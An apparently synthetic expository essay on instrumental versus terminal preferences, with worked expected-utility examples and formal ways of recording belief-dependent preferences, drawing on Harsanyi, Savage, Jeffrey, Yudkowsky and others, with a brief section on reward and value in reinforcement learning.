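# Instrumental and Terminal Preferences: How to Represent What People Want Only Because of What They Believe

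## Preferences, beliefs and expected utility

People want some things for their own sake and others only because they believe those things lead to something else. A person with a headache usually wants relief for its own sake. A person looking for a hammer usually wants it to hang a picture, and will stop looking on discovering that the picture came with an adhesive strip. Philosophers call the first preference terminal (or intrinsic, or final) and the second instrumental. The headache and hammer examples come from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Economists need the distinction when they judge whether a policy leaves people better off, moral philosophers when they ask what is good for someone, and, more recently, computer scientists when they build systems that infer people's goals from their choices. All of them face the difficulty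 that an instrumental preference rests on a belief about the world that can be false.

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi imagines a patient, Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. The best medicine for it is A, but Ron prefers B to A because he thinks B is the best. B would do very little against his type of pneumonia. Harsanyi gives no numbers, but suppose Ron believes that A would cure him with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.8, while the true probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

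### What a preference is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular person ranks one thing above another. This is different from one thing being better than another in some impersonal sense. It is also different from a desire, which in Harsanyi's usage is a favourable attitude towards a single object. Ron may desire both medicines, since he thinks either would be better than nothing, but only his preference between them determines which bottle he asks for.

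Asking which desire is stronger doesn't settle what someone prefers either, because "stronger" has several meanings. In Harsanyi's example, Jack, a heavy smoker, decides after much soul-searching that he should quit and seeks medical help, but still smokes whenever he has the urge. His desire to smoke has more effect on what he does than his desire to quit, and he may feel it more intensely, yet he prefers to quit. Cases like Jack's make it awkward to equate preference with choice, as "revealed preference" theory in economics does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead take preference to be a kind of judgement that explains choices. Ron prefers B on either view, since he judges it to be better and would also choose it.

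Decision theorists write B ≻ A for "Ron prefers B to A", B ∼ A for "Ron is indifferent between B and A", and B ≽ A for "Ron finds B at least as good as A". They usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the person finds at least one as good as the other. They also usually assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. Both assumptions have critics. Ron may have no view about a third medicine he has never heard of, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires him to form one. The standard defence of transitivity is the "money pump" argument. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the option he started with and less money.

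### Utility and expected utility

If a person's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, we can assign each option a number, called its utility, so that preferred options get higher numbers. Nineteenth-century economists used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure and took people to be maximising their happiness. Since Pareto, and especially since Hicks, economists have mostly treated utility as a convenient mathematical representation of preferences, whatever those preferences are for. A utility function can therefore represent the preferences of a parent who makes sacrifices for a child.

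Numbers that record only the order of a person's preferences are enough for choosing between certain outcomes, but not when the person is unsure what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker would most like to stay dry with free hands, next to stay dry while carrying the umbrella, and least of all to get wet. If these outcomes are scored 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain and leaving it yields 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, so the walker should take it. If they are scored 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. What the walker should do therefore depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value, which their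 order doesn't show.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, saw that gambles can be used to measure the distances between outcomes. We can set Ron's utility at 100 for a cure and 0 for no cure. To find his utility for an outcome in between, such as survival with lasting breathlessness, we offer him a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble that brings a cure with probability *p* and no cure otherwise. We then adjust *p* until he doesn't mind which he gets. If this happens at *p* = 0.75, breathlessness has a utility of 75. We are free to choose the zero and the unit, as with temperature, so we could score a cure 5 and no cure 1 without changing the preferences they represent. Ron's 100 also cannot be compared with another patient's 100 without further assumptions.

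The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the person performs the act:

EU(*a*) = Σ P*ₐ*(*o*) · U(*o*)

Here *a* is the act, *o* ranges over the outcomes, P*ₐ*(*o*) is the probability of *o* given *a*, and U(*o*) is the utility of *o*. In this scheme, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, outcomes are the objects of a person's non-instrumental preferences and acts are the objects of instrumental ones. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the best-known version, added states of the world, which are facts outside the person's control that determine which outcome an act will bring. For Ron, the relevant fact is whether his type of pneumonia responds to A, to B, to both or to neither. Savage thus separates beliefs, which are about states, from desires, which are about outcomes.

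If a cure is worth 100 and no cure is worth 0, then the expected utility of A, given Ron's belief about it, is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30. The other figures are calculated the same way.

| Medicine | Chance of cure, as Ron believes | Expected utility by his beliefs | True chance of cure | Expected utility by the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 30 | 0.9 | 90 |
| B | 0.8 | 80 | 0.1 | 10 |

B is ahead by 50 according to Ron's beliefs, and A is ahead by 80 according to the facts. Both calculations are legitimate, because the formula does not specify which kind of probability to use. The probabilities may be a person's degrees of belief, objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. The figures of 30 and 80 explain why Ron asks for B. There is nothing wrong with his reasoning, since he prefers the medicine he thinks most likely to achieve his end. The figures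 of 90 and 10 measure how well each medicine would actually achieve that end. Harsanyi writes that Ron acts against his true interests if he takes B. Ron's informed preference, the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, is for A.

The 100 in these sums could have been any positive number. If Ron wants to recover at all, and cure and no cure are the only outcomes, the medicine with the better chance of a cure has the higher expected utility. He and his doctor can therefore agree completely about what matters to him and still rank the two medicines in opposite ways. The size of the number matters when the medicines also differ in some other way that Ron cares about. If A required a painful injection, which Ron counted as a loss of 5, its expected utility would fall to 25 by his beliefs and to 85 by the facts. The injection would change the ranking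 only if A's advantage in the chance of a cure were smaller than 5/100, or 0.05.

### Two ways to record what Ron wants

Suppose someone has to write down what Ron wants, for a nurse on the next shift or for a machine that will later act on his behalf. They might write "B over A", or they might write "recovery, and B because he believes it cures". The first entry is a single ranking, which orders the options without recording why. The second, once numbers are added, is a belief-and-utility representation. It stores the probabilities separately from the utilities of the outcomes and computes the ranking of the medicines from both.

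On the day Ron speaks, the two entries lead to the same prescription. They differ once a laboratory identifies his pneumonia and Ron accepts the result. The short entry has no connection to the laboratory's finding, so it stays the same until somebody asks Ron again. In the long entry, 0.9 and 0.1 replace 0.3 and 0.8, which reverses the ranking without changing the value of recovery. The central question about instrumental preferences is whether a record of people's preferences should include the beliefs they rest on, so that the preferences change when the beliefs do. Both options have drawbacks. The short entry is easy to keep because Ron's word is enough, but it would be identical for a patient who knew all the medical facts and had promised his sister to try B first. The long entry requires a correct account of Ron's reasons. A clerk who recorded a medical belief when the real reason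 was a promise would later switch the patient to A against his will.

The same ambiguity arises wherever people rank things that they mean to use. Economists commonly describe options as bundles of goods, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she intends to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. New information can also reverse a preference more than once. In an exercise from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a person wants an invitation to a party, stops wanting it on hearing that Bob will be there, and wants it again on hearing that there will be free beer. The person may have felt the same about Bob and about beer throughout, though an observer who recorded only the rankings would report two changes of mind. Schwarz uses the term "intrinsic utility function" for the part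 of a person's goals that stays fixed in such a case. It assigns a number to each way of settling everything the person ultimately cares about, and any such function is compatible with any set of beliefs.

A preference is belief-dependent if it would change when some factual belief changed, as Ron's preference for B would. Economists also use the term for cases in which people enjoy or suffer from the beliefs themselves. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2022) surveys such models of emotions and of concern for one's image, and *Additive-Belief-Based Preferences* (Dillenberger and Raymond, 2020) mentions the pleasure of looking forward to a holiday and the worry before a medical procedure. Ron may well take comfort in his faith in B, but he would prefer B even without that comfort, because he believes it will lead to his recovery.

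### State, reward and value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, has its own terms for ends and means. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define the basic ones in "Finite Markov Decision Processes", a chapter of their textbook on the subject. At each step the learner is in some state, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. "State" here means the learner's present situation, whereas Savage used the word for an unknown fact about the world. The reward measures how good it is to be in a state now. The value of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from that state onwards.

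Ron's treatment with B is a small example with three steps. First he queues at the pharmacy with a fever, which is unpleasant and has a reward of −2. Then he takes the medicine, which he neither likes nor dislikes, for a reward of 0. Finally, he is either well, for a reward of 100, or still ill, for a reward of 0.

| State | Reward | Value by Ron's beliefs | Value by the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
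| Queueing for B | −2 | 78 | 8 |
| Taking B | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| Well again | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Still ill | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can calculate the value of each state by working backwards from the end. Taking B has a reward of 0 and, Ron believes, leads to a reward of 100 with probability 0.8, so its value is 80. Queueing has a reward of −2 and leads to taking B, so its value is 78. With the true probability of 0.1, the values drop to 10 and 8, but the rewards stay the same. Queueing is the only state with a negative reward, yet it has a high value under Ron's beliefs, entirely because of what he expects to follow. Value also depends on what he does next. If he were going to leave the bottle unopened, and could not get well without it, queueing for it would have a value of −2.

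Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, connect reward and value with the distinction between ends and means. A reward function should express a person's terminal goals. Value also includes anticipated reward, so a state's value also reflects its usefulness as a means. In tasks that never end, the sum of rewards can grow without limit, so Marklund and colleagues subtract from each reward the best long-run average reward the learner could achieve. The distinction between reward and value still holds after this adjustment.

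Sutton and Barto advise designers to use reward to tell the learner what to achieve, not how to achieve it. They say a chess program should receive reward for winning, but not for capturing pieces or controlling the centre. A program rewarded for captures might find a way to take its opponent's pieces even if doing so lost it the game.

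## What makes a preference instrumental or terminal

A chess program's designer can reward winning and ignore captures because everyone knows that players capture pieces in order to win. It is harder to tell which things people want as ends, and ordinary language is little help. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, observes that a man may want his sister to live and want to give her penicillin, and that English uses "want" for both. Most writers on the subject discuss wants or desires, but what they say also applies to preferences if, as Harsanyi defines it, desiring something means preferring having it to not having it.

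Georg Henrik von Wright made an early version of the distinction between instrumental and terminal preferences in *The Logic of Preference* (1963), which Liu (2008) quotes in *Changing for the Better*. If someone prefers claret to hock because a doctor has told him that claret is better for his stomach, von Wright calls the preference extrinsic, since the reason for it is a judgement that one wine is better. If the man simply likes claret more, his preference is intrinsic. Von Wright confined his logic to intrinsic preferences on a single occasion, which left out the reasons for preferences and the ways they change.

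His division differs slightly from the one between means and ends. In Liu's summary, a preference is extrinsic if the person holds it because one thing is better than the other in some explicit respect. A drinker who prefers claret because it is less sweet has an extrinsic preference, but she isn't hoping that the dryness will lead to anything. A definition of instrumental preference therefore has to cover the man with the bad stomach but not her.

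### Explaining one preference by another

The obvious proposal is that a preference is instrumental if the person holds it because of another preference and a belief about how to satisfy it. Strohmaier and Messerli develop a definition of this kind in *Preference Change* (2023), calling instrumental preferences "derived" and terminal ones "fundamental". Suppose someone offers you one of two lottery tickets, and you don't mind which. If you then learn that the left-hand ticket has won, you will prefer it, because you already preferred a winning ticket to a losing one.

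"Accounts for" covers two relations here. Your preference for winning makes you prefer the left-hand ticket, and it also justifies that preference. Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental if no other preference, combined with the relevant beliefs, accounts for it in these ways. They expect the two relations to coincide in a mind that is working well, but describe a case in which they don't. A person's preference for David Bowie over the Bee Gees might somehow give rise to a preference for studying mathematics over sociology, with no belief connecting the two. The taste in music would then explain the preference for mathematics without justifying it. Dealy (2024), in *On Giving Yourself a Sign*, makes a similar point about someone who wants to go to medical school. We expect an explanation like "I want to become a doctor" rather than "I was brainwashed", even if the latter is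 true.

Two people can have the same preferences but differ in which are instrumental and which are terminal. Suppose one believer prefers to obey God because she prefers to do good and thinks God commands what is good, while another prefers to do good because she prefers to obey God. They may agree on every question of conduct, but the preference to obey God is instrumental for the first believer and terminal for the second.

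The definition would be of little use if every preference were justified by another. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that the chain of preferences would then be infinite or circular. A finite brain can't store infinitely many preferences, and a circular chain justifies none of the preferences in it. Someone who prefers philosophy to finance because she prefers thought to money, and prefers thought to money because she prefers philosophy to finance, has not given a reason for either. Many chains also end quickly in practice. A person may prefer the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5. Happy childhood reading may have caused this preference, but none of her other preferences justifies it.

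However, people often stop too early when they trace their own chains of means and ends. In Yudkowsky's example, a supporter of a gun ban wants it in order to reduce crime, and may need a moment to see that less crime is itself a means to longer and happier lives. An opponent who also wants less crime, but expects a ban to increase it, disagrees only about the facts. Yudkowsky thinks people on opposite sides of such a disagreement often mistake each other for sociopaths because beliefs about means and beliefs about ends feel the same from the inside.

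### Losing the belief

A second proposal is to test whether the preference would disappear if the person lost the relevant belief, which avoids asking what explains what. Dealy describes Joe, a health enthusiast who would immediately lose his desire to exercise if he stopped believing that exercise causes good health.

Whether a preference counts as instrumental or terminal depends on which belief we take away. Strohmaier and Messerli, citing a book by the philosopher Richard Bradley, report that the economist Ken Binmore counts a preference as intrinsic only if nothing the person could learn would change it. Bradley objects that hardly any preference would pass this test. For example, we want to be rich, attractive and healthy, but not if others would envy us enough to kill us. Strohmaier and Messerli add the case of a sociable person who loses interest in company after a letter tells him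 that someone he loves has died. The letter changed what he wants, even though he had never wanted company as a means to anything that the letter ruled out.

We can test whether a preference is instrumental by asking whether it would vanish along with the belief that it serves some further end. Because this test removes only beliefs about means, it handles both Joe's desire to exercise and the sociable man's love of company correctly. It is a good test but not a definition, since an instrumental preference can outlast the belief. People don't always update their wants when their beliefs change. A man who wants a hammer only to hang a picture may learn at lunch that the picture came with an adhesive strip, and still turn into the hardware shop on the way home because he hasn't put the two thoughts together. A preference can also come to serve a different end. Joe might lose his faith in exercise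 on the day his insurer starts paying him to do it. He would still want to exercise, and still only as a means.

### Utilities and expected utilities

Yudkowsky proposes to "forget English" and define the two kinds by their places in a calculation. His decision system takes a list of outcomes and a list of actions and works out each action's expected utility, as with Ron's two medicines. Suppose the sister's survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0, and she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. Giving it then has an expected utility of 0.9, and withholding it 0.3. Terminal values are the utilities of outcomes, while instrumental values are the expected utilities of actions, which depend on beliefs. Both are numbers, but Yudkowsky treats them as different types, like integers and floating-point numbers in a programming language that never converts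 one into the other.

Yudkowsky uses this distinction against the claim that everyone is selfish. A philosopher says that a mother who helps her son really wants the pleasant belief that he is doing well. Someone objects that a mother may die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, which won't give her any pleasant beliefs. The philosopher answers that she must still have attached a feeling of importance to that choice. According to Yudkowsky, this answer swaps one type for the other. The philosopher began with a claim about which futures the mother wants and ended with one about the state of mind that made her act. Her action did come from something in her head, but it doesn't follow that what she wanted was also in her head.

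People can want something terminally and still reject it because of its consequences, so the simplest definition, that people want terminal things regardless of their consequences, fails. Yudkowsky would not give his sister penicillin if her survival would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, and that definition would absurdly imply that he doesn't want her to live for her own sake. In the same decision system, her recovery and the black hole are parts of one outcome with one utility. He gives no figures for this case, but suppose that her life still adds 1 and the loss of the Earth subtracts 1,001, so the combined outcome is worth −1,000. If her recovery is certain to cause the black hole, giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × (−1,000) = −900 and withholding it has one of 0.3 × (−1,000) = −300. He should withhold it, although he values her life as much as before.

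This system has no instrumental values, because actions lead directly to outcomes. They appear once we represent how events cause other events. If some state B usually leads to C however B comes about, a planner who wants C can save effort by looking for ways to reach B. For Yudkowsky, instrumental value is only this shortcut, and a planner should drop it wherever B would not lead to C. Someone who wants to drive to the supermarket wants to get into the car, but he will not tear the door off with a steam shovel to get in. He also will not set off if the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate he was going to buy.

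A definition by type is weak because someone has to write the list of outcomes. If a programmer lists "crime falls" and "crime does not fall", lower crime becomes a terminal value, even if people want it only for the sake of something else. One remedy is to make each outcome a complete possible world, with every fact settled, so that no further consequences can be left out. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a version of this by Bradley, in which the most fundamental preferences are between single worlds and all others follow from them. But the brain can't store a ranking of all possible worlds. This is one reason Strohmaier and Messerli allow fundamental preferences about less than a whole world, such as a preference for one kind of music over another.

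Complete worlds are still useful for making comparisons. If two worlds are alike in everything else the brother cares about, he prefers the one in which his sister is alive to the one in which she is dead. If she is equally well in two worlds but has penicillin in her blood in only one, he has no preference between them. These comparisons show that her survival is his end and penicillin only a means, without requiring that he want her to live regardless of what else would happen.

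### Mixed preferences and parts of an end

Harsanyi analyses preferences by the attributes of the things a person is choosing between. Some attributes make a thing suitable as an end and others make it an effective means, and we often care about both. We may prefer concert A to concert B because the music will be better and because we expect to learn something or meet our friends there. Suppose a listener values the music at 10 for A and 7 for B, values meeting her friends at 8, and thinks the probability of meeting them is 0.5 at A and 0 at B. A leads by 14 to 7, with three points of the lead coming from the music and four from the friends. If she hears that her friends are staying at home, A still leads by 10 to 7, so someone who watched only her choice would conclude that the friends had never mattered.

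The mixture of instrumental and terminal preference also depends on the alternative. If the music at B were worth 12, she would still choose A, by 14 to 12, but only because of her friends. Her preference for A over B would then be entirely instrumental, even though she would enjoy the music at A for its own sake. Harsanyi notes that practical considerations often decide such choices. A music lover may go to the worse concert because the better one costs too much or is too far away.

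Philosophers usually reserve "instrumental" for things a person wants merely as a means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a father who wants his child to do well, partly for the child's sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep, has both an intrinsic and an instrumental desire. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss a citizen who prefers democracy to authoritarian rule for itself and also because she thinks it reduces corruption. We could describe her as having one preference that would survive if she stopped believing that, or two preferences with the same content. They think the choice between these descriptions is partly a matter of psychology, and their account doesn't depend on it.

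A different difficulty arises when what a person wants is an instance or a part of the end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a drunken reveller wakes someone who would like to shout at him but wants not to give in to the urge. If she keeps quiet so that he won't throw rocks at her window, her silence is a means. If she keeps quiet because she wants to be civil and tolerant, her silence is an instance of tolerance, not a cause of later tolerance. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder discuss such wants as "realizer" desires. Finlay's *Motivation to the Means* similarly distinguishes constitutive means, which are identical with the end, from means that only cause it. Putting coins into a vending machine causes a thirsty person to get a soda, whereas flipping a switch can be the same action as turning on the light.

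Realizer preferences depend on beliefs as much as instrumental ones do. If the woman in bed came to think that ignoring people is a form of contempt, she might open the window and speak to him. Her view of what counts as tolerance would have changed, rather than her view of what causes it.

### Beliefs that are not about means

Suppose someone hopes to win the first prize in a draw, a week in Florida, because she expects warm weather there. She then hears that the week will be cold and wet, and would now rather win the second prize, a set of saucepans. Her preference depended on a belief about the weather, and winning the trip would not have changed the weather. For some travellers, the trip is a means to lying in the sun. Their preference is instrumental and needs two beliefs, that the trip will take them to Florida and that Florida will be warm. But another traveller may want a warm week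 by the sea for its own sake. She learns from the forecast that the prize is not the thing she wanted, but she learns nothing new about what the prize would lead to.

Dealy gives a cleaner case. Tom has texted Judy to ask whether she likes him, and he badly wants her to answer "Yes". He wants that answer because it would be a sign that she likes him, not for its own sake or because he thinks it would make her like him. Dealy calls such desires "signatory", a term from the philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley. They are extrinsic and depend on a belief, but the belief is about evidence rather than causation.

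Perhaps Tom wants the text as a means of knowing how Judy feels. Dealy answers with a deliberately strange example. Patrick, who loves alligators, believes that an infallible predictor spared an alligator's life if and only if she foresaw that it would rain in Bangkok tomorrow and that Patrick would never learn of it. Patrick hopes that it will rain in Bangkok and that he won't find out. He wants the rain as a sign that the alligator was spared, but he doesn't want to learn anything from it.

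Someone who mistakes a plastic apple for a real one may want to eat it. In ordinary speech, he does want to eat that object, although eating it would give him nothing he cares about. His preference is real but mistaken, like Ron's preference for medicine B. Whether it is also instrumental depends on why he wanted an apple.

| Preference | Belief it depends on | What the belief is about | Instrumental? |
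|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a sister penicillin | It will cure her | What the act causes | Yes |
| Keeping quiet, in order to be tolerant | Silence is tolerant | What the act amounts to | No |
| Winning a warm week in Florida, for its own sake | Florida will be warm | Circumstances that the trip leaves unchanged | No |
| Getting a "Yes" from Judy | It shows that she likes Tom | What the text is evidence of | No |
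| Eating a plastic apple | It is a real apple | What the object is | Only if he wants an apple for something else, such as nourishment |

All five preferences are belief-dependent because they would change if the belief did. Someone who recorded only beliefs about causes would miss the beliefs that three or four of the preferences depend on.

### Preferences without reasons

Some preferences don't seem to be based on any belief. Harsanyi calls these unreasoned, and explains them by the psychologists' Law of Effect. When an action has satisfying results, we become more inclined to repeat it, mostly without noticing. A man who has drunk coffee every morning for years has good reason to go on, since he has always enjoyed it. But he has never compared it with most other drinks, and he may have no opinion about which is best. Harsanyi doesn't think this matters much, because a better drink would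 make little difference to the man's life and the habit saves him from having to decide every morning.

The same kind of learning can go wrong. Someone who once had a bad teacher may dislike a stranger many years later because the stranger has the teacher's accent, and may never realise why. No preference or belief justifies the dislike, so it is fundamental if every preference that isn't derived from another is. But it would be strange to say that avoiding people with that accent is one of the person's ends. A preference may serve nothing further, but that doesn't show that the person values its object for its own sake.

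People can also forget why they want something. A person who finds "hammer" on her shopping list may not remember that she wanted it to hang a picture. Yudkowsky suspects that we don't store the whole history of how we came to value things. We can try to recover it by asking whether we would still want X if Y were true, but he warns that badly chosen dilemmas mislead people.

### When a means becomes an end

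Harsanyi thinks that ends and means are less distinct in life than in theory, mainly because we often take up an activity as a means and come to like it for its own sake. He calls this "transmutation", after the alchemists' supposed conversion of iron into gold. An engineering student learns mathematics because engineers need to calculate, and after a while finds it interesting in itself, without having intended to. The change can also be deliberate. A lonely man sets out to make friends because his life would be better with some, then realises that he will benefit most if the friendships are real. He therefore tries to care about his new friends for their own sake, and succeeds.

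Harsanyi believes that such changes can make life more meaningful, but he also describes people who centre their lives on making money, seeking status or keeping fit, and neglect things of much greater intrinsic value. He thinks this goes against their informed preferences, although it is disputed whether a terminal preference can be mistaken.

Transmutation shows that the explanatory definition has to concern a person's present reasons. The need to calculate will always explain how the student came to mathematics. If that were enough to make his preference instrumental, he could never come to love the subject for itself. The lonely man's case is harder, because self-interest explains why he set out to care about his friends and may still make him glad that he does. But when he sits up with a sick friend, his own interest is not what he cares about. Self-interest helped produce the new preference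 but is not his reason for holding it now, much as the letter about a death changed the sociable man without giving him a new means to an old end.

The counterfactual test works better because it applies at a particular time. If the university announced that software would do all engineering calculations, a new student might drop mathematics, while the student who had come to value it for its own sake might continue. By the same test, the man who hoards money has a terminal preference for it if he would keep accumulating it after learning that he could never spend it.

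Defining the two kinds by type makes transmutation look most mysterious. The student used to value mathematics only for its probability of leading to a career, and now it has a utility of its own. Yudkowsky's system has no operation that turns an instrumental value into a terminal one. With a fixed utility function, an instrumental value can change only if a belief does, and the student may have learned nothing new about what mathematics leads to.

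One could deny that the student's ends have changed. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that everyone has the same stable tastes, and that apparent changes of taste come from changes in people's information and circumstances. On their account, as Strohmaier and Messerli describe it, people who gave up the padded shoulders of the 1980s had always wanted social distinction, which padded shoulders no longer provided. The student, similarly, might always have wanted intellectual excitement and discovered that mathematics supplies it. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that such a model can fit almost any behaviour. They object that the hidden tastes and beliefs it needs may be at least as ad hoc as a change of taste, and that we would expect some causes, such as heroin's effects on the brain, to alter preferences directly. One sign of what the student wants is whether he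 would give up mathematics for chess once he found chess more exciting. He should be willing to if excitement is all he wants, but may not be if he has come to love mathematics.

### A working definition

The explanatory definition handles these cases best if it concerns the person's present reasons and allows a preference to be partly instrumental and partly terminal. A preference for X over Y is instrumental to the extent that the person now holds it because they believe X leads to something else they want. It is terminal to the extent that they would favour X for itself if X and Y were the same in everything else they care about. Belief-dependent preferences are a wider class than instrumental ones, because the belief they depend on need not be about means to an end.

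Realizer preferences fit the definition awkwardly. We can't ask whether the woman in bed would prefer silence to shouting if both were equally tolerant, because in her view being tolerant that night consists in staying silent. It seems best to call her preference extrinsic and belief-dependent, but not instrumental. The definition is also vague about habits. The coffee drinker would reach for coffee with everything else equal, but he might have no answer if someone asked whether he valued it for itself. Nor is it clear when the student's preference becomes terminal. Halfway through his degree, he may do the exercises partly for the exam and partly for pleasure, and neither he nor his teachers could say how much each contributes.

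## How a belief-dependent preference is written down and updated

An instrumental preference depends on a belief and a further want, but people usually state only the preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well abandon the preference. Economists, philosophers and logicians write such preferences down in several formal ways, which differ in where they put the belief.

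Suppose a shopper values healthy teeth at 10 and decayed teeth at 0, and dislikes the taste of fluoride enough to subtract 1. She thinks her teeth will stay healthy with probability 0.8 if she uses fluoride toothpaste and 0.5 if she uses plain toothpaste. Fluoride scores 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 and plain scores 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she prefers fluoride. She then reads a study that convinces her fluoride does nothing for teeth like hers, and she lowers her probability for fluoride to 0.5. Fluoride now scores 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 and plain still scores 5, so her preference reverses, even though she values healthy teeth and dislikes the taste as much as before.

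If *p* is the chance of healthy teeth with fluoride, she prefers fluoride when 10*p* − 1 > 5, that is, when *p* is above 0.6. At 0.6 she is indifferent. A study that lowered *p* only to 0.65 would cut fluoride's lead from 2 to 0.5, but she would still choose it.

### A single ranking

The shortest record of the shopper's preference is "fluoride ≻ plain". Like the note that Ron wants "B over A", it leaves out the reason. It also doesn't show how close the shopper is to switching, because it records only the order, and values of 2 and 1 give the same order as 7 and 5.

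A ranking can still change if someone supplies a new comparison. In the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's theory of such changes, the input is a sentence like "plain is better than fluoride", and the rest of the ranking has to adjust to it. But the sentence doesn't determine where everything else should go, as the Encyclopedia explains with brands of mustard.

Suppose the shop also sells a charcoal toothpaste, which contains no fluoride and has a slightly odd taste that lowers its score by 0.5, to 4.5. The shopper's original order is then fluoride (7), plain (5), charcoal (4.5). After the study it should be plain (5), charcoal (4.5), fluoride (4). But someone who has only the ranking, and hears only that she now prefers plain to fluoride, can't tell whether fluoride should also fall below charcoal. Hansson, as described by Strohmaier and Messerli, suggests choosing the new ranking that differs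 from the old one in the fewest comparisons. Here that means swapping fluoride with plain and leaving both above charcoal, which is wrong because her preference for fluoride over charcoal depended on the same belief. Hansson's theory allows for extra instructions about which items to move first, but whoever gives them would need to know about the belief. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in another work called *Preference Change*, object that his model leaves out the interaction between beliefs and preferences.

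### Savage's acts, states and consequences

In Savage's scheme, the shopper's acts are choosing one toothpaste or the other, and the states are possible facts about her teeth. Each act has one consequence in each state.

| Act | Teeth stay healthy either way (0.5) | Teeth stay healthy only with fluoride (0.3) | Teeth decay either way (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoride | Healthy, bad taste: 9 | Healthy, bad taste: 9 | Decayed, bad taste: −1 |
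| Plain | Healthy: 10 | Decayed: 0 | Decayed: 0 |

Fluoride's expected utility is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7, and plain's is 0.5 × 10 = 5. After the study, the shopper thinks that no teeth like hers depend on fluoride, so the 0.3 moves from the middle column to the right-hand one. Fluoride's expected utility falls to 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4. The probabilities of the states represent her belief, and the utilities of the consequences, which haven't changed, represent her terminal preferences.

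This separation limits the preferences we can represent. As Strohmaier and Messerli point out, Savage's theory has no preferences over states, although the shopper might well wish that she had the kind of teeth that stay healthy whatever she does. The utility of a consequence also can't depend on the act that produced it. If she would take more pride in healthy teeth that she had looked after, we would have to list "healthy through care" and "healthy by luck" as different consequences. We can often redescribe consequences this way, but the descriptions can become unwieldy.

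Savage's format also doesn't prevent someone from filling it in badly. Suppose a clerk notices that the shopper always buys fluoride and concludes that she likes having fluoride on her teeth. He records a 0.5 chance of healthy teeth with either toothpaste and gives fluoride itself a utility of 3. Fluoride then scores 5 − 1 + 3 = 7 and plain scores 5, just as in the correct table, because different splits between belief and utility can produce the same scores. But the study doesn't change the clerk's table, so fluoride will still score higher.

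### Jeffrey's propositions

Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* appeared in 1965, did away with the division into acts, states and consequences. In his theory people have preferences between propositions, such as that the shopper uses fluoride, that her teeth stay healthy, or that fluoride works. Each proposition has a desirability, which is the average value of the possible worlds in which it is true, weighted by how probable each of them is given that proposition:

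v(*X*) = Σ P(*w* | *X*) · u(*w*)

Here the sum runs over the worlds *w* in which *X* holds, and u(*w*) is the value of *w*. If only the shopper's teeth and the taste matter, we can group the worlds in which she uses fluoride into those with healthy teeth, worth 9, and those with decayed teeth, worth −1. The desirability of using fluoride is therefore 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7, as in Savage's theory.

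In Jeffrey's theory, even the desirability of an end, such as healthy teeth, can depend on beliefs about means. Savage, by contrast, would treat healthy teeth as part of a consequence with a fixed utility. Suppose the shopper thinks she is equally likely to use either toothpaste. She gives probability 0.4 to using fluoride and having healthy teeth, and 0.25 to using plain and having healthy teeth. The desirability of healthy teeth is therefore (0.4 × 9 + 0.25 × 10) / 0.65, or about 9.4. After the study both probabilities are 0.25, and the desirability rises to 9.5, because healthy teeth are now weaker evidence that she has put up with the taste of fluoride. Only the values of single worlds, which Bradley treats as fundamental, do not depend on her beliefs.

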